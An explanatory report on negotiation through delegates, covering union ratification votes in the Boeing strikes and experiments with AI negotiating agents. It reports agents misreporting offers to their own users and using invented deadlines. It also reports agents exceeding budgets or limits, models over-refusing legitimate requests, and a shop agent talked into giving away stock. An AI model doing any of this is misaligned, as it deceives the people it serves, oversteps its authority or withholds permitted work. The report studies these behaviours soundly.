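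## What do union mandates and ratification votes show?

Governments rarely reject a treaty their envoys have signed. Union members vote every few years on whether to accept a deal, and their votes show how a negotiator fares when thousands of people have to approve the result.

### How a bargaining team gets its mandate

In 2024, 33,000 machinists at Boeing, mostly in Washington state, needed a new contract. Their union, the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers (IAM), asked members what they wanted through surveys, emails and meetings, according to *IAM Victory at Boeing* (Harkum, 2025), an article in the union's own magazine. The union's opening demands included a 40 percent pay rise over three years and the return of a traditional pension that Boeing had frozen.

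In July the members met in Seattle, and 99.9 percent voted to sanction a strike. A vote like this lets union leaders threaten a strike before the company makes an offer. Members lose nothing by voting yes at that stage, and even someone who would settle for a modest pay rise wants the company to fear a strike. So Boeing could learn little from the vote about the lowest offer the members would accept.

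The two bargaining teams exchange proposals, starting with work rules and moving on to pay. Members then vote on any tentative agreement. Boeing's *Bargaining Process* explains that the machinists need a simple majority of votes cast to ratify, and that the same ballot asks whether to strike if the contract fails, which requires two thirds. In 2002, 62 percent of voting machinists rejected Boeing's offer but only 61 percent backed a strike, so the contract took effect anyway, as PLANSPONSOR's *Boeing Workers Say "No" to Contract* reported.

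In *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), Richard Walton and Robert McKersie named the bargaining within each side "intraorganizational bargaining." They distinguished two conflicts a negotiator can face there. In a boundary conflict, members want much the same thing but expect more than the other side will give, or disagree about how much to risk for it. In a factional conflict, members want different things, such as higher pay now or better pensions later.

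The political scientist Robert Putnam applied this idea to treaties in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). One of his examples shows how binding instructions can go wrong when a group has factions. Suppose 45 percent of a union's members would vote for a deal that puts the money into pay and against one that puts it into pensions. Another 45 percent would do the reverse. The last 10 percent would vote for either but prefer pensions. Either deal would pass with 55 percent. But if the members chose between the two beforehand, pensions would win, and a negotiating team ordered to get pensions would have to turn down a pay deal that the members would have ratified.

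### How the need for approval can help a negotiator

A union negotiator who says "my members would never pass that" is relying on what political scientists call the Schelling conjecture. It holds that a negotiator who needs approval from someone harder to please can get better terms, because the other side knows that a worse deal would fail. This is a form of commitment in which the members hold the power to refuse.

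Putnam defines a side's win-set as the set of deals its constituents would approve. A smaller win-set shifts the outcome in that side's favour, but if the two sides' win-sets no longer overlap, no deal can win approval on both sides.

Suppose each union member has a minimum pay rise they would vote for, and these minimums are spread evenly from zero to 12 percent. The company would pay up to 10 percent, and the negotiators settle halfway between 10 percent and the smallest rise the membership would ratify.

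| Share of members who must vote yes | Smallest rise that passes | Agreed rise |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 6% | 8% |
| Two thirds | 8% | 9% |
| Nine tenths | 10.8% | No deal |

Under the nine-tenths rule there is no deal, although 83 percent of members would have voted for a 10 percent rise. *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power* (Haller and Holden, 1997) finds both effects in a formal model: a group can get a larger share by requiring a supermajority, but a minority may then reject a deal that benefits the group. In a later model, in *Group bargaining* (Sethi and Yoo), a group's share also rises with the majority it requires and does not depend on the group's size.

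The company can use the same tactic. If its board refuses to approve more than 7 percent, a union that needs a two-thirds vote to ratify gets nothing.

In the example, both negotiators know exactly what would pass. Putnam points out that negotiators with this knowledge would never agree to a deal that the members would reject, so a rejection means someone misjudged the members. He calls the result involuntary defection, since the negotiator breaks a promise without wanting to. Fear of it can also hurt a negotiator, because an employer has little reason to make its best offer to a union leader who may not be able to get it passed.

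Later theory mostly supports the conjecture, with conditions. König and Slapin (2004) cite a model in which a tough legislature helps its government only if the legislature is not too tough. Many models assume that voters compare the proposed deal only with having no deal. In Humphreys's model, in *Strategic Ratification*, voters can also reject an acceptable deal because they expect a better one. He finds that the need for approval then helps negotiators in a wide range of cases where going without a deal hurts everyone, including some where earlier models predicted no effect.

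The field evidence is weaker. Hug and König (2002) note that the case studies in a 1993 book Putnam co-edited gave hardly any general support to his simple hypothesis. The closest laboratory evidence is the experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen, in which responders who could commit to a minimum gained less than theory predicted. But each responder decided alone, so the experiment did not test the effect of votes.

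### How often members vote no

William Simkin, who headed the US government's mediation service in the 1960s, reported that union members rejected about 14 percent of the settlements in the service's active cases in the 1967 fiscal year, up from about 9 percent three years earlier. These disputes had needed a mediator, so the rejection rate for all contracts was probably lower. Nobody seems to publish a comparable figure today.

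There are signs that rejections have become more common. Jacobin's *What to Do When Your Union Contract Is Voted Down* (2026) describes executives from large unionised companies complaining at a December 2022 meeting that members kept voting deals down, sometimes several times. OPB's *Portland union rejects deal, continuing longest strike in city history* (2026) reports that about 83 percent of a union of Portland city employees voted against a tentative agreement in early December 2026. The same week, Bombardier workers in Quebec rejected their second tentative deal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bombardier workers reject second tentative deal, setting stage for ‘pressure tactics’* (2026). But newspapers cover rejections far more than routine approvals, so these examples can't show how common rejections are.

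Members who vote no may wait a long time for the next offer. United Airlines flight attendants rejected a deal in July 2025, with 71 percent voting against it, according to Bloomberg Law's *United Air Flight Attendants Reject Higher-Paying Contract* (2025). They approved another in May 2026, with 82 percent in favour on a turnout of almost 89 percent, according to United AFA's *Tentative Agreement Ratified!* (2026). The second deal brought their first pay rise in six years and 741 million dollars in back pay.

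### Boeing's machinists in 2024

Boeing made the machinists four formal offers.

| Date | Pay rise over four years | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | 25% | 94.6% voted no and 96% voted to strike |
| 23 September | 30% | The union held no vote, and Boeing withdrew the offer in October |
| 23 October | 35% | 64% voted no |
| 4 November | 38% | 59% voted yes |

The union's negotiators had unanimously backed the first offer. Their leader, Jon Holden, recommended it but predicted that members would vote to strike, according to *Boeing machinists vote to strike after 95% reject contract* (Koenig and Valdes, 2024). Harkum writes that over 96 percent rejected the offer, but that was the share who voted to strike.

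Before the vote, a Boeing executive told workers that the company "did not hold back with an eye on a second vote". One worker told reporters he hoped the second offer would be the one workers were looking for. As Humphreys's model predicts, he was voting by comparing the offer with what might come next.

Boeing called its second offer "best and final" and publicised it to workers without first bargaining over it with the union. Union leaders refused to hold a vote by Boeing's deadline, OPB (2024) reported. They surveyed members instead and said the response was overwhelmingly against the offer, but gave no figures, according to The Washington Times (2024).

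Boeing learned a good deal about its workers' limits from the October vote. Koenig (2024), in *Boeing union workers are voting on another contract offer*, reports that support had risen from 5 to 36 percent, which made Boeing's leaders think a deal was close. They added only three percentage points to the pay rise, which was enough to win ratification. Koenig also reports that the ratification bonus rose from 7,000 to 12,000 dollars, but according to IAM's summary, the new figure combined the old bonus with a 5,000-dollar retirement payment already on offer. Weeks without pay had probably made some voters more willing to accept too, and union leaders warned that later offers might be worse.

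The strike lasted 53 days. The machinists ended up with a pay rise of 43.65 percent, with yearly increases compounded, but did not get their pension back. Boeing also promised to build its next airliner in the Seattle area, which it had already promised in its first offer.

By Boeing's figures, average pay would reach $119,309 a year by the end of the contract, compared with $106,350 under the first offer. The strike cost the average machinist about $11,000 in wages, less whatever the union paid in strike benefits. The extra pay in the last year of the contract alone should more than make up for that loss.

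The members did much better than their negotiators had thought possible, and the strike contributed to this as well as the vote. Bank of America estimated that the strike cost Boeing about 50 million dollars a day (Koenig, Wasson and Schoenbaum, 2024, *Boeing factory strike ends as union workers vote to accept contract*). Voting no while continuing to build planes would have been much less effective. The result also gives members a reason to reject Boeing's first offer next time, and gives Boeing a reason to hold back some concessions from that offer.

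### Boeing's fighter-jet workers in 2025

A year later, about 3,200 IAM members who build military aircraft near St. Louis also rejected the first offer their leaders recommended. The leaders had called the offer, a 20 percent raise over four years, a "landmark" agreement, but members voted overwhelmingly against it, Fortune (2025) reported. Boeing responded by withdrawing a $5,000 signing bonus. It restored a bonus in September, but members overruled their negotiators again, according to FlightGlobal.

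The union then held a vote before it had a deal with Boeing. Its members voted on a contract that the union had written itself, and 90 percent approved it. Boeing could have ended the strike by signing, with no risk that members would reject the deal. But Boeing had already dismissed the vote as a "publicity stunt", according to Business Day's *Striking Boeing workers back union’s contract proposal* (2025), and did not accept the contract.

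In October, strikers rejected Boeing's fourth offer by 51 to 49 percent. *Boeing strike in St. Louis ends after union approves new contract* (Rivas, 2025) reports that Boeing then moved some money from shares to cash but said its next offer stayed within the economic value of the earlier ones. Boeing had also begun hiring permanent replacements, and would guarantee the strikers their jobs only if they accepted the offer. In November, 68 percent voted to accept it.

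The workers got a 24 percent rise over five years, which is slightly less per year than the first offer, and their signing bonus was 6,000 dollars instead of 5,000. A worker on the average base pay of 75,000 dollars had lost about 21,000 dollars in wages over the 102 days.

The St. Louis members were at least as willing to reject an offer as those in Seattle. But Boeing had kept its fighter production going with other staff, so their refusal put less pressure on the company. Needing approval gives a negotiator little leverage if the other side can manage without a deal.

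### What American law says about negotiators without authority

American law requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith, though neither has to make a concession. Negotiators don't need the power to sign a final contract, and a union can make any deal subject to a vote. But an employer that sends someone who can only carry messages risks a finding of bad faith, because the union has nobody to bargain with. The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces these rules, weighs the negotiator's lack of authority along with the employer's other conduct. An employer that sent an AI negotiator allowed only to repeat one offer would run the same risk.

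An employer can't force a union to hold a ratification vote, because how a union consults its members is an internal matter. In *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that a company had broken the law by refusing to sign any contract without a clause requiring workers to vote on the company's last offer before they could strike.

The best-known case about rigid offers involved General Electric. After a strike in 1946, Lemuel Boulware, a company vice-president, developed the method known as Boulwarism. The company researched what its employees wanted, worked out what it considered a fair offer and presented nearly all of it at once. It then promoted the offer directly to employees and said it would change the terms only if the union produced new facts. In 1960 a union struck against such an offer and gave up after about three weeks.

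The Board found in 1964 that General Electric had bargained in bad faith, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding in 1969. The court objected to the way General Electric combined a take-it-or-leave-it offer with a publicity campaign about never giving way, which left the company hardly able to change its position. The court did not ban firm offers or good first offers.

General Electric had staked its reputation on its offer, a kind of commitment Schelling described, and this was part of what made its conduct illegal. The duty to bargain applies only to employers and unions, so someone selling a used car can still advertise a fixed price and refuse to discuss it.

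### When a user approves an AI negotiator's deal

A car buyer who must approve any deal an AI negotiator makes has the same protection as a union member who votes on a contract. If the AI misread the instructions or overlooked a clause, the buyer can still refuse, provided the seller knows the deal isn't binding yet.

Whether approval also improves the price depends on who approves. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 20,000 dollars for a car, the seller would accept 17,000, and they settle halfway, at 18,500. If the delegate has the same limit as the buyer, requiring the buyer's approval changes nothing, because the seller expects the buyer to approve any price up to 20,000. But suppose the buyer's husband must also agree, and he thinks the car is worth 18,500. If the seller believes this, the halfway price falls to 17,750. If the husband thinks the car is worth only 16,500, there is no sale.

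A refusal must also hurt the seller. Union members who vote "no" can stop a factory for weeks, while a buyer who taps "reject" on a phone may delay the seller by only ten seconds before the AI negotiators resume.

Approval given out of habit provides neither protection nor leverage. Suppose the delegates have agreed on 18,500 dollars, and the seller's delegate adds a 300-dollar "preparation fee" to the final text, which the buyer's delegate misses. If the buyer approves without reading, the seller gains 1,800 dollars from the deal instead of 1,500. If the buyer reads the text and walks away, the seller gains nothing. Adding the fee is therefore profitable if the chance that the buyer reads the text is below one in six. A purchasing manager who approves sixty deals in a morning probably reads fewer than that, and a supplier that deals with the firm every week can find out by adding fees and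 seeing whether they are approved.

More frequent reading helps only if the buyer is prepared to walk away. If the buyer only asks the seller to remove the fee, the seller still gets 1,500 dollars and has lost nothing by trying to charge it.

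## How much do instructions change what AI negotiators obtain?

Results from experiments in 2025 and 2026 conflict on whether a principal gains more by improving the prompt or by paying for a better model. Anthropic ran two trial markets in which the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. In two other experiments, people wrote their own prompts, and results varied a lot depending on who wrote them.

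### Telling the agent to bargain hard

*Project Deal*, the first of the two markets, took place in December 2025. Anthropic gave 69 employees 100 dollars each, and their agents traded snowboards, books and other belongings on the company's chat system. The agents listed over 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total. Once trading began, they never consulted the employees and closed deals without their approval. Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment.

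Anthropic ran this market four times at once, with the same people, goods and instructions. The employees exchanged goods according to only one of the runs. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are 12 to 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

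The tone of the instructions seemed to matter much less. Some participants wanted their agents to start with very low offers, while others worried about looking like hagglers in front of their colleagues. Anthropic had Claude identify from the interviews which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their goods than other sellers, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference was about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which could also be chance.

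This is weaker evidence against tough instructions than it looks. The experiment assigned models at random, but people chose their own tone, and those who chose toughness may have differed in other ways. Each person also made only about five deals. Anthropic's figures for buyers have a margin of error of almost $4 either way, so an aggressive instruction could have saved a buyer as much as Opus did without the experiment detecting it.

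In the second market, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded to find them one they would enjoy. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model still affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the first result.

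Tone did matter in the international competition that Vaccaro and colleagues organised. All 253 entrants had to use the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so only their prompts differed. Each entrant's agent bargained with every other agent over the price of a chair and the terms of a tenancy and a job. The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate how much warmth each prompt called for.

Agents with warm prompts reached deals more often than colder agents but got less from the deals they made, while dominant agents got more. When failed talks were included, warm agents still earned more points in the tenancy and job scenarios, which had several issues to trade.

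The used-car sale shows how this can happen. Suppose a warm delegate sells the car in nine out of ten negotiations and gains $1,400 each time, while a hard one sells it in seven out of ten and gains $1,700. The warm delegate averages $1,260 per negotiation and the hard one $1,190. The competition had no second buyer waiting, but if another buyer will turn up tomorrow, the owner loses little when a negotiation fails, and the hard delegate is the better choice.

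Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* quotes a similar caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers. Curhan expects warmth to matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however rudely the other behaves.

As in Project Deal, nobody assigned the tone at random, so an entrant who thought to ask for warmth may also have written a better prompt in other respects. But each agent had about 200 negotiations, which makes it possible to detect much smaller effects than in a market where people made five deals each.

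### Who writes the prompt

*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) compared negotiations between people with negotiations between AI agents that people had written instructions for. Results varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people did, although agents might have been expected to make results more alike, since a shy person's agent needn't be shy.

They also matched each agent with many opponents, which let them separate the agent's own performance from its luck in opponents. Results depended on who wrote the instructions as much as on the information or code the agents shared, and often more. The writers' gender and personality helped predict how their agents would do, although the agents had no access to either. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those among people who bargained in person. Imas, Lee and Misra call the skill of getting an agent to pursue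 what one wants "machine fluency", and found that people differ widely in it.

Anthropic acknowledged that its result is somewhat in tension with this. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic built Project Deal's prompts from interviews, whereas participants in *Agentic Interactions* wrote their own. If one system writes everybody's prompt, being bad at writing prompts hurts a person less. A firm whose staff vary in this skill might therefore do better to have software interview them than to have them write their own prompts.

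The competition's entrants were even less like ordinary users. They practised on the sale of a lamp, saw how their agents did in the sale of a table, and then had five days to revise their prompts for a contest with prizes. According to Walsh, the overall winner told its agent to work through its goals, its possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making an offer. GPT-4o-mini doesn't normally reason at length unless prompted to. Most leading models of late 2026 do so without prompting, so this instruction probably helps less now.

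All these comparisons also depend on what the experimenters chose to vary. Opus and Haiku are far apart in ability, while a request to be friendly and a request to be tough may lead to similar behaviour. Every entrant in the competition used the same model, so the model couldn't explain any of the differences between them. Nobody has yet given a large group of ordinary people both a wide choice of models and the time to improve their prompts.

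### Numbers work better than adjectives

Unlike an instruction to be aggressive, a number doesn't leave the model to decide what to ask for. Numbers had large effects in two experiments described earlier, as patience settings in Liang and Xu's supply contracts and as buyers' budgets in *The Automated but Risky Game*.

Cosentino and colleagues had copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. They drew each agent's priorities at random, so price mattered a great deal to some agents and very little to others. Across 123 talks about a sedan, the final price followed the first price either agent proposed and had little to do with how much either cared about price.

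Cosentino and colleagues observed the opening prices but did not assign them, so their data can't show how much a seller would gain by opening $1,000 higher.

Opening prices may also explain part of the advantage of stronger models. In Project Deal, Opus opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid. Haiku opened at $40 for the same stone and sold it for $35. An owner might have closed some of that gap by telling Haiku to open at $60, without paying for a better model. However, this is a single example, and Anthropic presumably picked it because the difference was striking.

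The sellers' agents in the car negotiations got little extra money for their concessions. When buyer and seller wanted different versions of a feature, such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its way in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the type of car or the interior got an average price within 1,000 dollars of what sellers got when they kept the version they wanted.

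Requiring the agents to ask for something in return didn't fix this. Before every offer, each agent had to name something to give up, something to demand for it, and a package that combined the two. When both agents knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent, though with 100 talks in each version, that rise could be due to chance. The problem was visible in one example, where the buyer proposed a reasonable package and the seller answered with another reasonable package that didn't fit the first.

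Giving an agent information about the other side could help the other side instead. When only the seller's agent had a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal. The seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain was too large for that. The seller's agent apparently used the list to find out what would please the buyer. A principal who passes on such information should tell the agent how to use it, for example "they need the car this week, so charge at least 500 dollars for fast delivery".

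Most of these results come from one model, which Cosentino and colleagues checked against DeepSeek-R1, another model from 2025. Newer models may be better at getting something in return for what they give.

### What a short interview can find out

In Project Swap, the employees each ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with the ones their agents produced after a five-minute chat. The agents ordered 61 percent of the pairs of books the same way their owners did, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agents still got about two in five pairs wrong.

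The agents traded well with what they knew. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners. If so, an owner would gain more from answering questions for another five minutes than from giving instructions on how to haggle. Taste in books is unusually hard to put into words, though, and someone selling a car can convey much more in five minutes.

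An interview can also miss something the owner thinks is too obvious to mention. One agent in Project Deal judged its owner's taste correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had, because nobody had told it that he didn't need a second one.

An agent that can go back to its principal has another chance to learn such things. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, measured the effect of this using eight recent models, seven bargaining games and 11,200 runs. In one version, the agent got a written description of what its user wanted and then bargained alone. In the other, it had to ask the user what they wanted, could consult them again during the talks, and needed their consent to close a deal. GPT-5.6 Terra simulated the users.

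Agents with an active user earned 13.7 percent more on average. If the user took part only in the first conversation, the gain was 7.0 percent. If the user only replied with phrases like "I'll leave it to you", there was no gain.

| Game | What the agents bargain over | Change in earnings with an active user |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | Price of one item | +35.8% |
| Ultimatum | Split of 100 dollars | +25.9% |
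| Service Contract | Hourly rate and length of contract | +19.2% |
| Bike Sale | Price | +12.4% |
| Car Sale | Price | +1.4% |
| CaSiNo | Food, water and firewood for two campers | +1.0%, could be chance |
| Deal or No Deal | Books, hats and balls | −0.7%, could be chance |

The gains came in games that are mainly about price or dividing a sum. In the last two games, where agents do well by finding out what each side values, an active user made no clear difference.

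Agents with active users made more aggressive opening offers on average, and these were associated with higher earnings. One possible reason is that a written description gives the agent the worst acceptable terms from the start, while a user who answers questions is likely to start with what they hope to get. If that is right, a principal could get some of the same benefit by putting the target at the top of the prompt and the limit further down. Pan and colleagues did not test this.

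Another possible reason is that the agents were getting advice from a second capable model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, gained 19.0 percent from having a user. The much stronger Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7 percent, which could be chance. But GPT-5.6 Terra gained 9.6 percent when a copy of itself played the user, so advice from a stronger model can't explain all of the gains. Real car owners may give worse advice than Terra.

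Agents also behaved worse when the user was attentive. Misconduct towards the other side, such as misleading statements and invented deadlines, roughly doubled, and in 14.3 percent of games agents behaved badly towards their own users, for instance by misreporting an offer. This misconduct was not associated with higher earnings. It appeared even when the user sent only bland replies, so a user's presence alone can make an agent behave worse.

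### Approving each offer or letting the agent act

People like to keep the final say over each offer, and this can cost them money. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew the others' values. Everyone played three games, with a different kind of help available in each. An adviser suggested a move that the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had already chosen. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not stop it. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could choose to play without help on any turn.

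When asked which they would use again, 44 percent of participants chose the adviser, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach. The rest wanted none of them. Many who liked the adviser said they valued keeping control.

Groups did best with a delegate available, capturing 62 percent of the possible gains, compared with 56 percent for the coach and 54 percent for the adviser. In an earlier experiment with the same game and no AI, groups had also captured 54 percent. If the delegate had no real effect, an advantage this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100, or 10 times in 100 after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. This is suggestive evidence of a benefit to groups, and the advantage for individual players was even less certain.

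The adviser and the delegate used the same model, so the difference probably came from what people did with the adviser's suggestions. The delegate proposed large, lopsided trades, such as many chips of one colour for a few of another, that left both sides better off. Players sent the adviser's offers unchanged only 71 percent of the time. People playing without AI had tended to make cautious one-for-one swaps, and players who edited the adviser's offers seem to have moved them back towards such swaps.

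A car seller could make the same mistake by rejecting a deal because including the winter tyres looks like giving something away. When the gains come from trading one thing for another, a principal who insists on approving offers should compare them by what they are worth, not by how even they look.

The players wrote no instructions, could not talk to each other, and had at most nine turns with each kind of help. The delegate also had a clear goal, because it knew exactly what every chip was worth to its player. The case for leaving an agent alone is weaker when it has a 61 percent grasp of its owner's taste.

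Principals also can't easily tell from their own satisfaction whether an agent is doing well. In Project Deal, people who lost money through a weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the deals that Opus and Haiku made for them as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could be due to chance.

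### When everyone uses the same instructions

Some advantages disappear when both sides have them. Anthropic estimates that switching the seller from Haiku to Opus raises the price by $2.68, while switching the buyer lowers it by $2.45. If both switch, the price rises by 23 cents, and both pay for a more expensive model.

The gains from more extreme opening offers cancel out in the same way. Suppose the car's seller opens at 21,000 dollars, the buyer opens at 16,000, and they meet in the middle at 18,500. If both read that extreme openings work and shift their offers further apart by equal amounts, they still meet at 18,500, after more rounds of haggling. The gains from an active user in Pan and colleagues' price games may also shrink when both sides have one, because only one side had a user in those experiments.

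Asking agents to be dominant can leave everyone worse off. When two agents bargain over a price, whatever one gains the other loses, so the competition's entrants had to average half of the gains from each deal, whatever they wrote in their prompts. If all had asked for dominance, they would still have averaged half, but probably of fewer deals, since aggressive agents reached deadlock more often.

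Warmth is different because much of its benefit comes from saving deals that would otherwise fail, which benefits both sides. The delegates in the chip game also helped other people. Players who made all their own proposals in a game with delegates earned about a fifth more than players in the experiment without AI, apparently because they received better offers, though that difference, too, could be chance. Still, a principal has little reason to fear that the other side will copy an instruction to look for trades that suit both sides.

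AI agents can get in each other's way even when they aren't competing. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on shared tasks such as spending a common budget or ordering food for a group. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person sent their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Naming a leader and stating clear priorities helped the agents that shared a budget. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the food orders. A single user can put priorities in a prompt, but the group has to agree on who leads and what the ordering system will block.

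## Do AI negotiators keep to their limits and keep secrets?

A buyer can tell an AI negotiator to pay no more than 18,000 dollars for a car and to keep that figure secret. In tests, the strongest models almost never exceed such a limit. They reveal secrets more often, and a clever seller can sometimes work out the limit even when the model hasn't revealed it.

### Going over budget

Zhu and colleagues had nine models haggle over real products in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) and measured how often a buyer's agent agreed to pay more than its budget. The rate ranged from 0.36 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. OpenAI's o3, the best negotiator of the nine, went over budget 2.73 percent of the time.

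All nine models are now out of date, but the pattern is still worth knowing. No model overspent unless its budget was below the list price. One of these budgets was even below the seller's cost, so the agent should have walked away. The overall rates therefore understate the risk for a buyer on a tight budget.

An agent can also exceed its budget while trying to get a discount. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of an agent with 500 dollars to spend on an iPhone that normally cost 1,000. The agent got the price down to 900 and bought the phone.

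Zhu and colleagues' agents negotiated by chatting, and another model, GPT-4o, read the messages to decide whether they had agreed and at what price. Some of the breaches may therefore be errors in which GPT-4o mistook a price that one side had only mentioned for an agreed price.

### Accepting a deal worse than none

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, removed that ambiguity by letting agents talk freely but requiring a separate command to make or accept an offer. Five models played both buyer and seller, against each other and against themselves, in 15,000 negotiations. In a third of these, the seller's minimum was higher than the buyer's maximum, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off than no deal.

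When a good deal was possible, every model broke its own limit less than 1 percent of the time. When none was possible, buyers broke theirs at most 0.4 percent of the time. Sellers did worse, with rates from zero for o3 to 2.3 percent for GPT-4.1.

How often the agents broke their limits depended heavily on the opponent, which these averages don't show. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5 percent of the cases where it should have walked away, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5 percent. A principal who tests a delegate only against a weak opponent will think it safer than it is. The prompt also helped the agents keep to their limits, because it made them compare each price with their limit, step by step, before deciding, which most people's prompts won't do.

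In December 2026 Yale publicised what is almost certainly this study. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026) repeats Yale's description of the five models as "leading" but does not name them. All five date from 2025.

Weak models have more trouble when they must calculate whether a deal is good. Liang and Xu studied supply contracts in which an agent had to work out its profit from a quantity, a payment and uncertain demand. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6 percent, and the companies' best models never did.

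*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on cases from a business-school negotiation course. Each case told both sides what they would get by walking away, and so the least they should accept. Even the worst performer, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5, kept to that limit 95 percent of the time, and the newest models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all did so at least 99 percent of the time. But the study started with 326 models and dropped those that didn't reliably walk away when no deal was possible, so these rates overstate how well AI negotiators in general keep to their limits.

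The leading models in *TERMS-Bench* reached agreement almost whenever they could but differed in how well they followed their rules, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that a model complies.

An AI negotiator that never breaks its limit in a test may still break it later. As a seller, o3 kept to its limit in all 1,000 negotiations where it should have walked away, but its true failure rate could still be about 0.3 percent, or 30 bad sales in 10,000 such negotiations.

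### Revealing the limit

The buyers' agents in *The Automated but Risky Game* had instructions not to reveal their budget "unless necessary". Many revealed it as soon as the seller asked. Sellers then moved their price towards the budget, sometimes above the list price, and the buyers accepted. The wording probably contributed, since a model can easily treat answering a direct question as necessary.

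Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. When playing the seller, three of the models often revealed their minimum early although they had been told not to, but the paper gives no rate. With GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini on both sides, the typical price was $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. People given the same roles typically settled at $230,000.

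Even when the agents could exchange only numbers, sellers using those two models revealed their minimum early by offering it as a price. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so these results mainly show how small models behaved in 2025.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models in June 2026 on a wider range of secrets. In one case, the owner of a used car wants $15,000 for it, would accept $12,000, and tells the agent to reveal neither her minimum nor her eagerness to sell. An agent can reveal her eagerness without mentioning a number, for example by remarking that she "seems pretty motivated". It can also keep her minimum secret in conversation but then write "willing to take $12k" in the advertisement.

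Nine models refused prying questions but still did what their principals asked. Three others, including GPT-5, refused almost everything. The ranges below cover the original tests and a later set of new ones.

| | Revealed a secret | Revealed a private limit | Refused a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine selective models | 12–18% | 2–9% | 9–14% |
| The three that over-refused | 1–3% | 0% | 67–82% |

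Some of these tests involve medical or workplace secrets, so the figures don't measure leaks in bargaining alone. The results for private limits are the closest match to bargaining, and the higher leak rate for those limits came from the new tests.

Li and Shi also wrote a prompt to make agents more loyal. Its rules include refusing without naming what is secret, since "I can't discuss that" reveals less than "I can't discuss her minimum price". Agents must also keep every offer strictly inside the limit and hold back any concession the principal has authorised only as a fallback. The prompt cut one model's failures from 25 to 12 percent, but it made no clear difference across the nine selective models and made the over-cautious models worse.

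They argue that the trade-off between leaking and refusing is built in, because nothing they tried got both rates low. But most of their attempts used small models with 8 billion parameters, so a stronger model might achieve low rates of both.

### Conceding too readily

An AI negotiator can obey its limit, keep it secret and still get a poor price. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer closed 67 percent of the gap between its last offer and its limit in each round, compared with 47 percent for o3. If a car buyer had a limit of 18,000 dollars and had offered 16,000, the next bid would be 17,340 dollars at Gemini's rate and 16,940 at o3's.

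As a buyer, Flash kept 24 percent of the gains in the deals it made, while o3 kept 47 percent. Conceding didn't bring Flash more deals, either. It reached agreement in 86 percent of the cases where a good deal was possible, compared with 98 percent for o3. Conceding fast does less harm after an ambitious opening. As a seller, o3 conceded faster than any other model, but it had opened at three times its cost and kept 77 percent of the gains.

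People can also wear an agent down. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded an AI agent running a small shop to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

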